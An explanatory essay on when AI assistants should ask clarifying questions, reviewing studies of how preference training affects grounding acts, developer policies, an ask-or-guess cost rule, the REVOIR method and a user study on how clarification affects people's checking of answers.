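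Over six repetitions of a word-guessing game, the trained Gemma model's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama model's by 14%. The listener, another AI, became more accurate as the messages got shorter. The training barely affected the models' general abilities. People still ended with much shorter messages, about 17 characters, but that figure excludes the 35.5% of human players who kept changing their descriptions, many of whom probably thought the game required it.

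*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that needs no human conversations. A speaker model writes four descriptions of the same picture, and a listener model guesses from each one. The training favors the shortest description that led to a correct guess over those that were longer or led to a wrong guess. For example, if the listener guesses correctly from "the red kite above the beach" and "red kite" but not from "kite", the training favors "red kite" over the other two. Because the listener remembers earlier rounds, shorter descriptions can succeed as the game goes on, and the speaker learns to use them.

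Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play as the listeners. Over a game, the model's messages became 41% shorter for photographs and 29% shorter for tangrams, while accuracy rose. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this model than to versions that hadn't learned to shorten. People could evidently understand short names from a model trained only with other models, which seems to conflict with the failures of GPT-5's mixed pairs. But these games had only four pictures, and the model had learned in training when a short name would work, while GPT-5 had been told to be brief.

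Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model rewarded only for correct guesses wrote messages that grew 7% longer over the game, and when the reward was only for brevity, the listener, in this case another AI, guessed little better than chance. This method and the one based on television scripts are both forms of preference optimization, so such training can teach a model to save its partner effort if the comparisons reward doing so.

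Even a short description can send someone searching through every picture on the screen. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) uses a model of where people look as they search, and trains the speaker on both that search and whether the listener finds the right picture. Outside a game, an assistant has to do more than be understood quickly. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a model that persuades someone to buy a product with a very short pitch that leaves out something important about it.

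## How preference training can discourage questions

The models that learned to shorten their names for things did so because researchers rewarded short names that worked. The comparisons used to train a general assistant may reward something less useful. A rater reads a request and two possible replies, then picks the better one. A question tends to look less helpful than an answer because it hasn't told the user anything yet. The rating also leaves out the work the user later does to notice and correct a wrong guess. If questions keep losing, preference optimization will teach the assistant to ask fewer of them.

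Herlihy and colleagues suspected that this was why GPT-4 answered even badly underspecified requests directly. The idea is plausible and popular, but the evidence for it is mixed.

### One pair of replies, scored twice

Suppose raters compare two replies to the shop owner's question, "Which was our best month?" The owner wants to know about profit, but the raters see only the question and the replies. The scores below are invented.

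| | Reply that answers | Reply that asks |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's first message | "December, with revenue of $41,000." | "By revenue or by profit?" |
| Score at this point | 7 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 |
| Owner's response | "No, I meant by profit." | "Profit." |
| Assistant's second message | "Sorry. By profit, it was March." | "March." |
| Score after all three messages | 5 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |

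Both conversations reach the right answer, but in the first one the owner had to catch the mistake. If the owner had meant revenue, the first reply would have been correct and the question would have added an unnecessary exchange. Scoring later doesn't always favor questions, because the score then depends on what the user wanted. Someone judging a single reply has to guess that. A rater who didn't write the request may well make the same guess as the model, that "best" means revenue, and so judge the first reply correct and the question pointless.

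Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit. Suppose 70% of raters choose the answer. A standard reward model gives each reply a score *r* such that

probability that raters prefer the answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(answer) − *r*(question)))

which puts the answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward high-scoring replies, while a penalty with weight *β* keeps it close to the model it started from. If training ran all the way to the best possible trade-off, the odds of asking rather than answering would become

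new odds = old odds × (0.3/0.7)^(1/*β*)

DPO is designed to reach the same result. An assistant that initially asked 10% of the time would end up asking 2% of the time with *β* = 0.5, and less than once in 40,000 times with *β* = 0.1, even though three raters in ten preferred the question. Real training stops well short of this limit. Preference optimization amplifies whatever the raters favor, so if most of them preferred questions for ambiguous requests, the assistant would learn to ask about those.

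### Simulated counselors and teachers

The best-known test of the idea is *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024). (Shaikh also led the later study of the WildChat logs.) They took 100 typed conversations from each of three collections in which one person plays an expert. The experts were crowd workers who had taken a tutorial in emotional support, teachers of English in a chat room, and persuaders asking for charity donations.

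For each message the expert had written, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and told it to write the next message in the expert's role. They left the model's own messages out of this history, so the model and the expert always responded to the same conversation. Both also used text, which removes one problem with comparing assistants to people talking face to face.

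GPT-4 labelled the messages. The first figure in the table is the share of the human expert's messages that contained each act, and the second is the share of GPT-3.5's messages that did.

| Conversations | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Clarification requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9%, 10.8% | 12.9%, 1.1% | 3.1%, 0% |
| English teaching | 12.0%, 11.6% | 16.6%, 5.7% | 3.8%, 0.6% |
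| Persuasion | 8.2%, 1.7% | 6.1%, 1.8% | 0.3%, 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues summarize this as 77.5% fewer grounding acts than humans. That figure averages the drops they report for the three kinds of act, and two of those drops are larger than the rates in the table imply. Adding up all the acts in each row gives a shortfall of 73% in emotional support, 45% in teaching and 76% in persuasion. GPT-3.5 clearly used fewer grounding acts, but the size of the gap depended on the task, and in the English lessons it asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did.

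Some of the shortfall probably comes from how messages were labeled. A message counted as an acknowledgment only if it did nothing else, and models seldom send a message that only says "I see". A reply that opened with "I understand" and then gave advice didn't count.

Clarification requests make up a small part of the gap, since the human experts rarely made them either. In one exchange, a student described being class leader as something like president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulated the student on the responsibility. In a sample of emotional support messages where the human had used a grounding act and the model hadn't, only about one in six of the missing acts that the researchers could classify was a clarification request. Most of the rest were expressions of empathy or questions that encouraged the person to say more.

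These experts are an odd standard for an assistant. A counselor's questions are part of the help, and someone who is upset may want to be asked, but a person who needs a spreadsheet formula mostly wants the formula. In the persuasion chats, the questions served the persuader, so a model that asked fewer of them did the other person no obvious harm. Nobody replied to the model's messages either, so the experiment can't show that asking fewer questions made work for anyone.

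### Before and after preference optimization

A gap between a finished model and a person could have many causes, so Shaikh and colleagues also trained a model themselves. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on conversations from the UltraChat dataset and saved ten versions along the way. Starting from the version that agreed most with the human supporters, they then ran DPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and saved ten more. Each version wrote messages for the emotional support conversations.

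They used Cohen's kappa to measure how consistently the model used an act at the same points as the human. Kappa showed no trend during fine-tuning but fell for all three acts during DPO. Its correlation with training steps was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarification requests, where −1 would mean a perfectly straight decline. These correlations show how steady each decline was, but little about its size.

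They also tested Llama 7B models from the Archangel collection, which were trained on real human feedback. Some were trained with DPO and others with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. The table gives the rate of each act, with kappa in brackets. The kappas in the first row come from pairs of therapists who wrote the next message for the same 50 conversations.

| Writer | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Clarification requests |
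|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.05% (0.48) |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.47% (0.12) |
| Mistral, after DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.93% (0.10) |
| Llama, pretrained only | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.3% (0.23) | 3.01% (0.14) |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.24% (0.14) |
| Llama, after DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.11% (0.05) |
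| Llama, after PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.58% (0.07) |

In all nine comparisons of models before and after preference optimization, agreement with the human fell and follow-up questions became 20% to 26% rarer. This is reasonable evidence that preference optimization, with the data of the time, made models less likely to ask people to say more and worse at matching a human's timing.

The evidence is much weaker for clarification requests, which are what the shop owner needed. Mistral asked for clarification about twice as often after DPO as before. Llama asked slightly less often after DPO and slightly more often after PPO. Shaikh and colleagues write that grounding acts decreased whichever algorithm they looked at, but this is true only of the Llama models, and only when the three acts are averaged. Mistral's total rose from 32.6% of messages to 36.0% because it acknowledged so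 much more often.

The Mistral result is also based on too few clarification requests to support a conclusion in either direction. The percentages fit about 4 requests before DPO and 8 after it, out of some 860 messages. Judging from the kappas, both versions seem to have asked at the same point as the human about twice. If so, the final model agreed less with the human only because it asked about four more questions in other places.

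A supporter might do equally well by checking a detail now or two messages later, so a question in a different place isn't necessarily a mistake. Even two therapists given the same conversation agreed only moderately, and their kappa of 0.48 for clarification requests is based on four examples.

### Which replies the raters rejected

The preference data provide more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. Shaikh and colleagues found that 13.8% of the preferred replies in UltraFeedback contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The dataset is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. Assuming that both percentages cover the same pairs, a reply with a question lost at least 57% of the time when the other reply had none (18.35 / (18.35 + 13.77) = 0.57).

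In the formula above, a 57% loss rate on every request would cut the odds of a question about eighteenfold at *β* = 0.1. But in the Mistral model trained on this data, follow-up questions fell by only a fifth, and clarification requests didn't fall at all. Training may have stopped far from the limit. The count also includes many questions unrelated to understanding the user, such as a quiz item, a line of dialogue in a story or "Would you like to know more?" Weaker models may also have written more questions along with worse answers, in which case the raters were rejecting the answers.

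The judgments in UltraFeedback came from a model, too, so they aren't evidence of how human raters feel about questions. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that people without special expertise, looking at one reply at a time, can mostly agree on whether it is accurate, relevant and clear. They think this leads raters to favor whatever addresses the prompt immediately. Testing this would require showing one group of people an ambiguous request with two possible replies, a good clarifying question and an equally short guess, and then showing another group how each conversation turned out.

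### Why telling a model to ask wasn't enough

If training has only made a model reluctant to ask questions, an instruction might fix that. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarification and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what people said, all "like a trained therapist" and without overdoing it.

With prompting, the model asked too many follow-up questions. They rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Clarification requests rose from none to 1.2%. The researchers conclude that prompting barely improves the timing of its questions and that the problem is "difficult to address by prompting alone".

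That seems too harsh on the follow-up questions. Their kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26, the highest of any model in the study and not so far below the 0.36 between two therapists. For clarification requests, kappa was −0.017, which the researchers describe as significantly worse than chance. The formula gives almost exactly that value if none of the model's roughly ten requests fell where the human had made one. But the human made only about 26 requests in those 860 messages, so ten requests placed at random would match 0.3 times on average, and usually not at all.

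Still, there is good reason to expect badly placed questions from an instruction like this one, because it makes the model more likely to ask about any message without helping it tell which messages are unclear. Suppose 30 messages in 1,000 call for clarification, and the prompted model asks about half of those and a tenth of the others. It will ask 15 useful questions and 97 useless ones. When most messages are clear, even a small increase in how often the model asks about them can add more useless questions than useful ones. A narrower instruction can do better, as Herlihy and colleagues found when they told models to ask only if an important detail was missing.

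### Other reasons a model might not ask

A model could learn to answer rather than ask before preference training begins. Pretraining doesn't look like the main source of this habit, since the Llama model with only pretraining asked for clarification in 3.01% of its messages, almost the same rate as the human supporters, though seldom at the same moments. Fine-tuning is a more likely source. Llama's rate dropped to 2.24% at that stage, a larger fall than either form of preference optimization caused. The two fine-tuned models also differed almost fivefold (0.47% and 2.24%) before preference optimization.

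In UltraChat, the fine-tuning data for Mistral, only 11.8% of the samples contain a question from the assistant. A model that imitates those conversations will mostly answer rather than ask. Shaikh and colleagues found no link between the amount of fine-tuning and agreement with humans, but all ten versions they tested had already been partly fine-tuned. If the model learned during the first tenth of its fine-tuning to answer everything, the later versions would show no trend.

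A model might also fail to notice that a request is ambiguous, in which case making it more willing to ask wouldn't help. This must happen often, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often pointed out what was missing from unanswerable math problems and then answered anyway.

People have a selfish reason to ask before writing a long answer, which is to avoid wasted effort. A model also lacks this reason, because long answers take it almost no effort. Preference optimization probably discourages questions further. Shaikh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that it leads to longer responses, and clarification requests are among the shortest useful replies. Raters who like long replies would vote against questions even if they had no opinion about questions themselves. The UltraFeedback count doesn't compare replies of equal length, so it can't distinguish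 a dislike of questions from a preference for length.

### What developers tell their models to do

Finally, a model may ask few questions because its developer wants it to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web before asking the user. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, the assistant should usually "take a stab" at the request and say what further information would help.

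| Request | What OpenAI wants | What OpenAI counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | Write a generic card |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another one | Ask which Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, or use what the assistant remembers about the user | Pick the San Francisco team with nothing to go on |
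| Translate code for a developer who wants only code back | Translate it, with the assumption noted in a comment | Ask where the code will run |

The second and third requests are ambiguous in the same way, yet OpenAI wants a guess for one and a question for the other, and doesn't explain why. Perhaps one Rochester is a much more likely guess than any one team, or a wrong list of colleges is less annoying than a wrong full roster. A rater would need to make equally fine distinctions to teach them to a model. That could fail with the Valentine's card, for example, because a rater looking at one reply might easily prefer a finished card to a list of questions.

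The shop owner's request resembles the one about Rochester. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant could reasonably have answered for revenue, as long as it said so and mentioned profit. Guessing without saying so would break the rule. An assistant that followed the rule perfectly might ask very few questions and state many assumptions, so it would score poorly in a study that counts only questions.

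OpenAI leans further toward checking first for agents that act on the user's behalf. The agent and the user should agree on the scope of the work to settle the most important uncertainties and avoid needless interruptions later. If a user asks the agent to clear out old promotional emails, it should propose archiving them and show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. OpenAI also warns that too many trivial confirmations could get users into the habit of approving everything.

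The rule has become more detailed over time. OpenAI's first version of the Spec, published in May 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record two updates to the Spec after the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the rule on asking. The same notes advertise GPT-5.4 as getting work done "with less back and forth". In ChatGPT, the model can show a plan at the start so that users can redirect it while it works. Users can then catch a misreading before the long answer arrives, but only if they read the plan and spot the problem. Another update, to GPT-5.3 Instant, reduced closing lines such as "If you want…", which a study of question rates might have counted as follow-ups.

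Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the subject more briefly. It says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so it is better to offer several, which also avoids a question. The document leaves Claude to judge which ambiguities are genuine. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution partly for use in training, so guidance like this can shape the model's behavior as well as describe it.

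A written policy doesn't rule out the effect of raters, because a developer can implement the policy by telling raters what to reward. Raters who had read OpenAI's examples might prefer the question about the Giants and reject the one about Rochester, and preference optimization would then teach the model to ask the first kind of question and avoid the second. The policies also can't explain the older results. Shaikh and colleagues collected their GPT-3.5 data in 2023, before OpenAI had published a Spec, and research projects produced the Mistral and Llama models using public data. The documents don't prove that current models comply, either, and OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

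### Whether the effect persists in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the checkpoint experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, or to have published a count of questions in the preference data used to train one. Outsiders would struggle to do either for the leading assistants, because they would need versions of the models from before and after each stage of training.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026) comes closest. It uses shopping dialogues in which a request could refer to more than one item on display, such as several jackets, to test whether common training techniques teach a model to ask only when the answer would narrow down the candidates. Its opening describes current models as trained to answer quickly and proactively, and therefore prone to picking a jacket without asking. But that description comes from earlier studies, and the paper also cites the 2024 results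 from Shaikh and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent finding that preference training caused the habit.

Newer training methods that don't use raters could also discourage questions. When a developer trains a model on coding tasks and scores each attempt by running tests, a reply that asks what the code should do passes no tests and gets no reward, while a guess will sometimes be right. The model can learn that asking helps only if something in the training answers its questions and scores what happens next. Developers can also encourage questions directly, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

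## When a question is worth the user's time

Developers can turn OpenAI's advice on when to ask into a short calculation by measuring both the harm of a wrong guess and the inconvenience of a question in seconds of the user's time.

### The ask-or-guess rule

Suppose a guess is right with probability *p*, and a wrong guess takes the user *F* seconds to fix. That includes reading the wrong reply, typing a correction and reading the new answer. A question takes *A* seconds to read and answer. It raises the chance of a right answer to *p′*, which usually stays below 1 because either side can still misread the other. On average, the user spends this much extra time:

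- if the assistant guesses, (1 − *p*) × *F*
- if the assistant asks, *A* + (1 − *p′*) × *F*

Asking takes less time when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

(*p′* − *p*) × *F* > *A*

The left side is the average repair time that a question saves, and the right side is the time the question takes. If *p* = 0.8, *p′* = 0.95, *A* = 10 seconds and *F* = 120 seconds, the question saves an average of 0.15 × 120 = 18 seconds of repairs and takes 10 seconds, so the assistant should ask. The user then loses 16 seconds on average, compared with 24 if the assistant guesses.

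| Situation | *p* | *p′* | *F* | *A* | Repair time saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.95 | 120 s | 10 s | 18 s | Ask |
| A more certain guess | 0.9 | 0.95 | 120 s | 10 s | 6 s | Guess |
| A mistake that is easy to fix | 0.8 | 0.95 | 30 s | 10 s | 4.5 s | Guess |
| A more certain guess, but a costly mistake | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1,200 s | 10 s | 60 s | Ask |
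| A vague question | 0.8 | 0.85 | 120 s | 20 s | 6 s | Guess |

With the values in the first row, guessing is better than asking once *p* rises above about 0.87. If a mistake takes 20 minutes to fix, as it might when a coding agent has built on it, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is below 0.94. The last row is for a question like "Could you clarify?", which takes longer to answer and resolves less of the uncertainty.

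*F* includes reading time, so it depends on the length of the assistant's answer. The shop owner could correct a one-line answer in perhaps 15 seconds, so a reasonable guess would do little harm. Four paragraphs take much longer to read, so an assistant that writes long answers has more reason to ask first.

The rule also depends on a good estimate of *p*. A model that is 95% sure of its guesses but right only 80% of the time will guess when it should ask, even if it does the arithmetic correctly.

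### Stating the assumption, or starting with a draft

An assistant can also guess and state its assumption, as in "December, by revenue". Suppose the added words take 2 seconds to read and cut the time to fix a mistake from 120 seconds to 40. With *p* = 0.8, the user then loses 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10 seconds on average, compared with 16 if the assistant asks and 24 if it guesses silently. A single line giving both months might take even less time.

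A quick draft can also help someone who needs to see an attempt before knowing what they want. Two lines of a Valentine's card in the wrong tone may help the user more than a question about tone would. The draft has to be short, though, because a long one is more than the user needs and takes longer to check. Making an attempt first works badly when the attempt is an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

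### Where the rule comes from

This reasoning is older than today's language models. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with the details filled in, whichever had the highest expected utility. For acting, that is

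expected utility = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

where *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment and each *u* rates an outcome from 0 to 1. The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. The ratings below are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

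With these ratings, LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78. Asking is the second-best choice whatever the user wants, so it is the best choice only when the program is unsure what the user wants.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should be more certain before opening one. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so LookOut should need less certainty before acting. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

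Horvitz also makes an early case for drafting first. The paper's principles include limiting the harm from poor guesses, letting users refine a result, and "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user pick the day. In the ask-or-guess rule, these principles mostly reduce *F*, so the program can guess more often.

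Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, applied the same approach to grounding. Their Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for the front desks of Microsoft's buildings, weighed the small trouble of asking someone to repeat a request against the greater trouble of going back over the conversation later. In one demonstration, a visitor stumbles over a request to get to building 25. The system rates a shuttle as slightly more likely than directions, but its confidence is too low to act on, so it asks, "Did you want directions?" *A Computational Architecture for Conversation*, which covers the same prototype, describes choosing questions by their value of information, meaning how much the answer should improve what the system does next.

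In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000), the same researchers suggest that people make similar comparisons in conversation. Their later design also learned from repairs, so if users kept correcting its guesses, it became less likely to guess in similar circumstances.

### What a question costs besides time

How much a question burdens the user also depends on how many came before it. In the receptionist, the burden rose rapidly with each further question about the same request, and Paek and Horvitz thought it might even grow exponentially. A list of five reasonable questions can therefore be a bad idea even if each one would be worth asking alone.

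The wording of a question matters too. When 104 people rated an automated receptionist's possible replies to a request it hadn't understood, they preferred "can you repeat that?" to "I need more information". One explanation Paek and Horvitz offer is that elaborating takes more effort than repeating. They also considered having the system pretend to have misheard when it had misunderstood. That might annoy people less, but it would also mislead them about the problem, and repeating the same unclear request more loudly wouldn't fix it.

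Questions about income, health or family may lead to better advice, but they also require the user to reveal something personal, and the user may not know how long the service will keep it. This loss of privacy is hard to measure in seconds, and the ask-or-guess rule leaves it out. An assistant can often avoid asking by covering the relevant cases in its answer. If someone asks which painkiller to buy, the assistant can say who should avoid ibuprofen, so the user doesn't have to say whether they are pregnant.

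### Estimating the value of a question

Language models make it possible to apply this idea to requests that no developer anticipated. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a method called REVOIR that does so while the assistant is in use, without extra training. (Developers can also use a similar trade-off as a reward in training.)

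For an ambiguous question, the model lists five things the user might have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates how a user with each of the five intentions would reply, updates its scores, writes the answer it would then give and rates that answer. The value of asking is the average rating, weighted by how likely each intention is, minus a penalty for the messages. The model asks its best question only if that value is higher than the value of answering now.

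Uncertainty about what the user means is worth a question only if it could change the assistant's answer. If December had been the shop's best month by both revenue and profit, asking "By revenue or by profit?" would have clarified what the owner meant but wouldn't have changed the answer. The assistant could have found this out by checking both columns first, without taking any of the owner's time.

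Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that if asking places no burden on the user, getting an answer can't make the expected result worse, as long as the assistant can choose the best response to what it learns. Asking doesn't help if the assistant would respond the same way to any answer.

They first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a model playing the user and another scoring the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version, the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer. In the other, the user could reject an answer and explain what they had meant. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

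| Method | First answer is final: questions | Score | Corrections allowed: questions + corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.49 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Reason, then ask or answer (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.45 | 4.1 + 0.8 | 0.49 |
| REVOIR, shortest message limit | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.56 |
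| REVOIR, longest message limit | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.56 |

The scores are close together, and even a model that only had to reword the right answer scored 0.62. REVOIR's main advantage here was that it asked about half as many questions as ReAct for a similar result. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR's answers were better than ReAct's. Methods that asked questions simply to reduce uncertainty did about as well as REVOIR with that model, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when the first answer was final.

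REVOIR's penalties measured the user's time imperfectly. A message carried no penalty up to a set length, which at the shortest limit was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. A short question with a short answer therefore carried no penalty, however annoying the interruption. Even at that limit, the method also processed about four times as much text as ReAct, so users might have to wait longer for a reply, and the penalties didn't include that wait.

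Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not replace this kind of calculation. With ReAct, it asked very few questions at reasoning-effort settings above low, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think reasoning models spend the extra effort composing a better answer and little of it assessing whether they need more information.

In the second test, an assistant cooked meals in a simulated household for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B and users whose preferences were new to the methods.

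| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 37% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, considering whole sets of preferences | 33–36% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, considering each preference separately | 50–51% | 2.0–2.2 |
| The same, with examples of other users' preferences | 56% | About 2 |
| Told every preference | 66% | 0 |

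Two well-chosen questions worked as well as 22 routine ones, but most of the improvement came from keeping track of each preference separately. The rule for deciding when to ask may have contributed less than it seems. When REVOIR considered whole sets of preferences, it did no better than ReAct, although it used the same rule and asked roughly as many questions. Tracking preferences separately probably helped the assistant both choose better questions and make better use of the answers.

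### Guessing first when corrections are cheap

When users could correct an answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. The total of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven message limits tested, including from 5.6 to 3.9 at the longest, and rose slightly at the shortest, from 1.9 to 2.2. None of the other methods adapted this way. If a user will readily say what is wrong, an assistant can learn as much about their meaning by giving a first answer as by asking a question, and that answer may already be right.

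Counting questions and corrections equally makes guessing look better than it is, because a user has to read and judge a wrong answer before correcting it. The simulated user also had access to the exact intended meaning and checked every answer against it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people judge a sample of the conversations, the people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. The sample is small, but it suggests that real users would sometimes have accepted a wrong answer that the simulated user rejected.

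An assistant can also guess first by covering several meanings at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, GPT-5.4-mini named Edmund Gwenn and gave the film's year, 1947. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer and added a sentence about the 1994 remake. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed four productions. When Gemini used more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. But the scoring didn't penalize length, so this result doesn't show that users would prefer the list. Claude's extra sentence would probably satisfy most people who meant the remake and take everyone else only a few seconds to read.

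### Errors the user does not notice

The simple rule assumes that users notice every mistake. Let *q* be the chance that the user notices one and *L* the cost if they don't. The average cost of a mistake is then

*q* × *F* + (1 − *q*) × *L*

and this replaces *F* in the rule. In the second row of the first table, a 90% chance of being right was enough to justify guessing. Now suppose that users miss 30% of mistakes, and that a missed mistake costs them half an hour. The average mistake costs 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 1,800 = 624 seconds, and a question saves 0.05 × 624 = 31 seconds, so the assistant should ask.

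This version still assumes that people check an answer equally carefully whether or not the assistant asked a question first. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested that assumption with 180 people recruited online. Each person used an assistant to make three everyday choices, such as buying earbuds, renting an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant answered immediately for half of them and first asked the other half two questions about their preferences.

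Every choice had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could either fit it themselves or pay someone else. The assistant asked about two of the three preferences. Its answers were about 200 words long and always followed the preferences people had given, but two of the three answers each person received broke one of the firm requirements. The assistant might recommend that someone fit the lock themselves, as they had asked, and mention that a bracket would take two weeks to arrive. People could catch this by comparing the answer with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

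| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Time on the evaluation page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged, out of 100 | 61 | 68 | Yes |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
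| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Faulty paragraphs left unchanged | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
| Noticed it or suspected a problem | 73% | 63% | No |
| Opened a source | 46% of answers | 37% of answers | No |
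| Mental demand of evaluating, out of 7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | No |

General trust in the assistant and ratings of how useful its answers were didn't differ significantly either. People found the questions useful and mostly didn't think answering them took much extra effort.

People who had answered the assistant's questions clearly accepted more of its answers, both correct and faulty. It is less clear that they missed more faults. Someone could reject a faulty answer because they disliked the recommended hotel, without noticing that it was over budget. People who hadn't answered questions had more reason to reject answers over taste, because the assistant had picked their preferences at random. They asked for changes to suit their taste after 19% of all answers, compared with 11% for the other group. This probably explains part of the 13-point gap in accepting faulty answers. More direct measures,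 such as whether people named the fault, also suggested that those who had answered questions missed more faults, but those differences could be due to chance. The study could also have been too small to detect a real difference.

The location of the fault had a clearer effect. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They named the fault in 23% and 37% of cases respectively. Both differences were significant, but there was no significant difference in how often people later said they had noticed the fault (37% and 43%). People who had answered no questions named the fault in 38% of cases, almost the same as the 37% for parts the assistant hadn't asked about. The questions seem to have made people less critical mainly of the parts they had just discussed.

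Zheng and colleagues suggest that a completed exchange makes a matter feel settled. For example, a person says they want to fit the lock themselves, the assistant agrees, and the person gives less attention to the delivery date. But the assistant's answers also matched people's preferences, which could have been enough to make them more acceptable. A third group, whose preferences the assistant knew without asking, would help separate these explanations.

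People kept a paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed its fault. Some may have decided that the requirement didn't matter much in an imaginary purchase. Others may have overstated what they had noticed, because the researchers explained each fault before asking about it.

### Whether less checking saves time

When an answer is correct, less checking saves the user time. People spent about 22 seconds less reviewing correct answers when the assistant had asked questions first, and they asked for fewer changes. But the researchers didn't count the time people spent answering the questions. If each took 10 seconds to answer, two questions would have used up most of the time saved.

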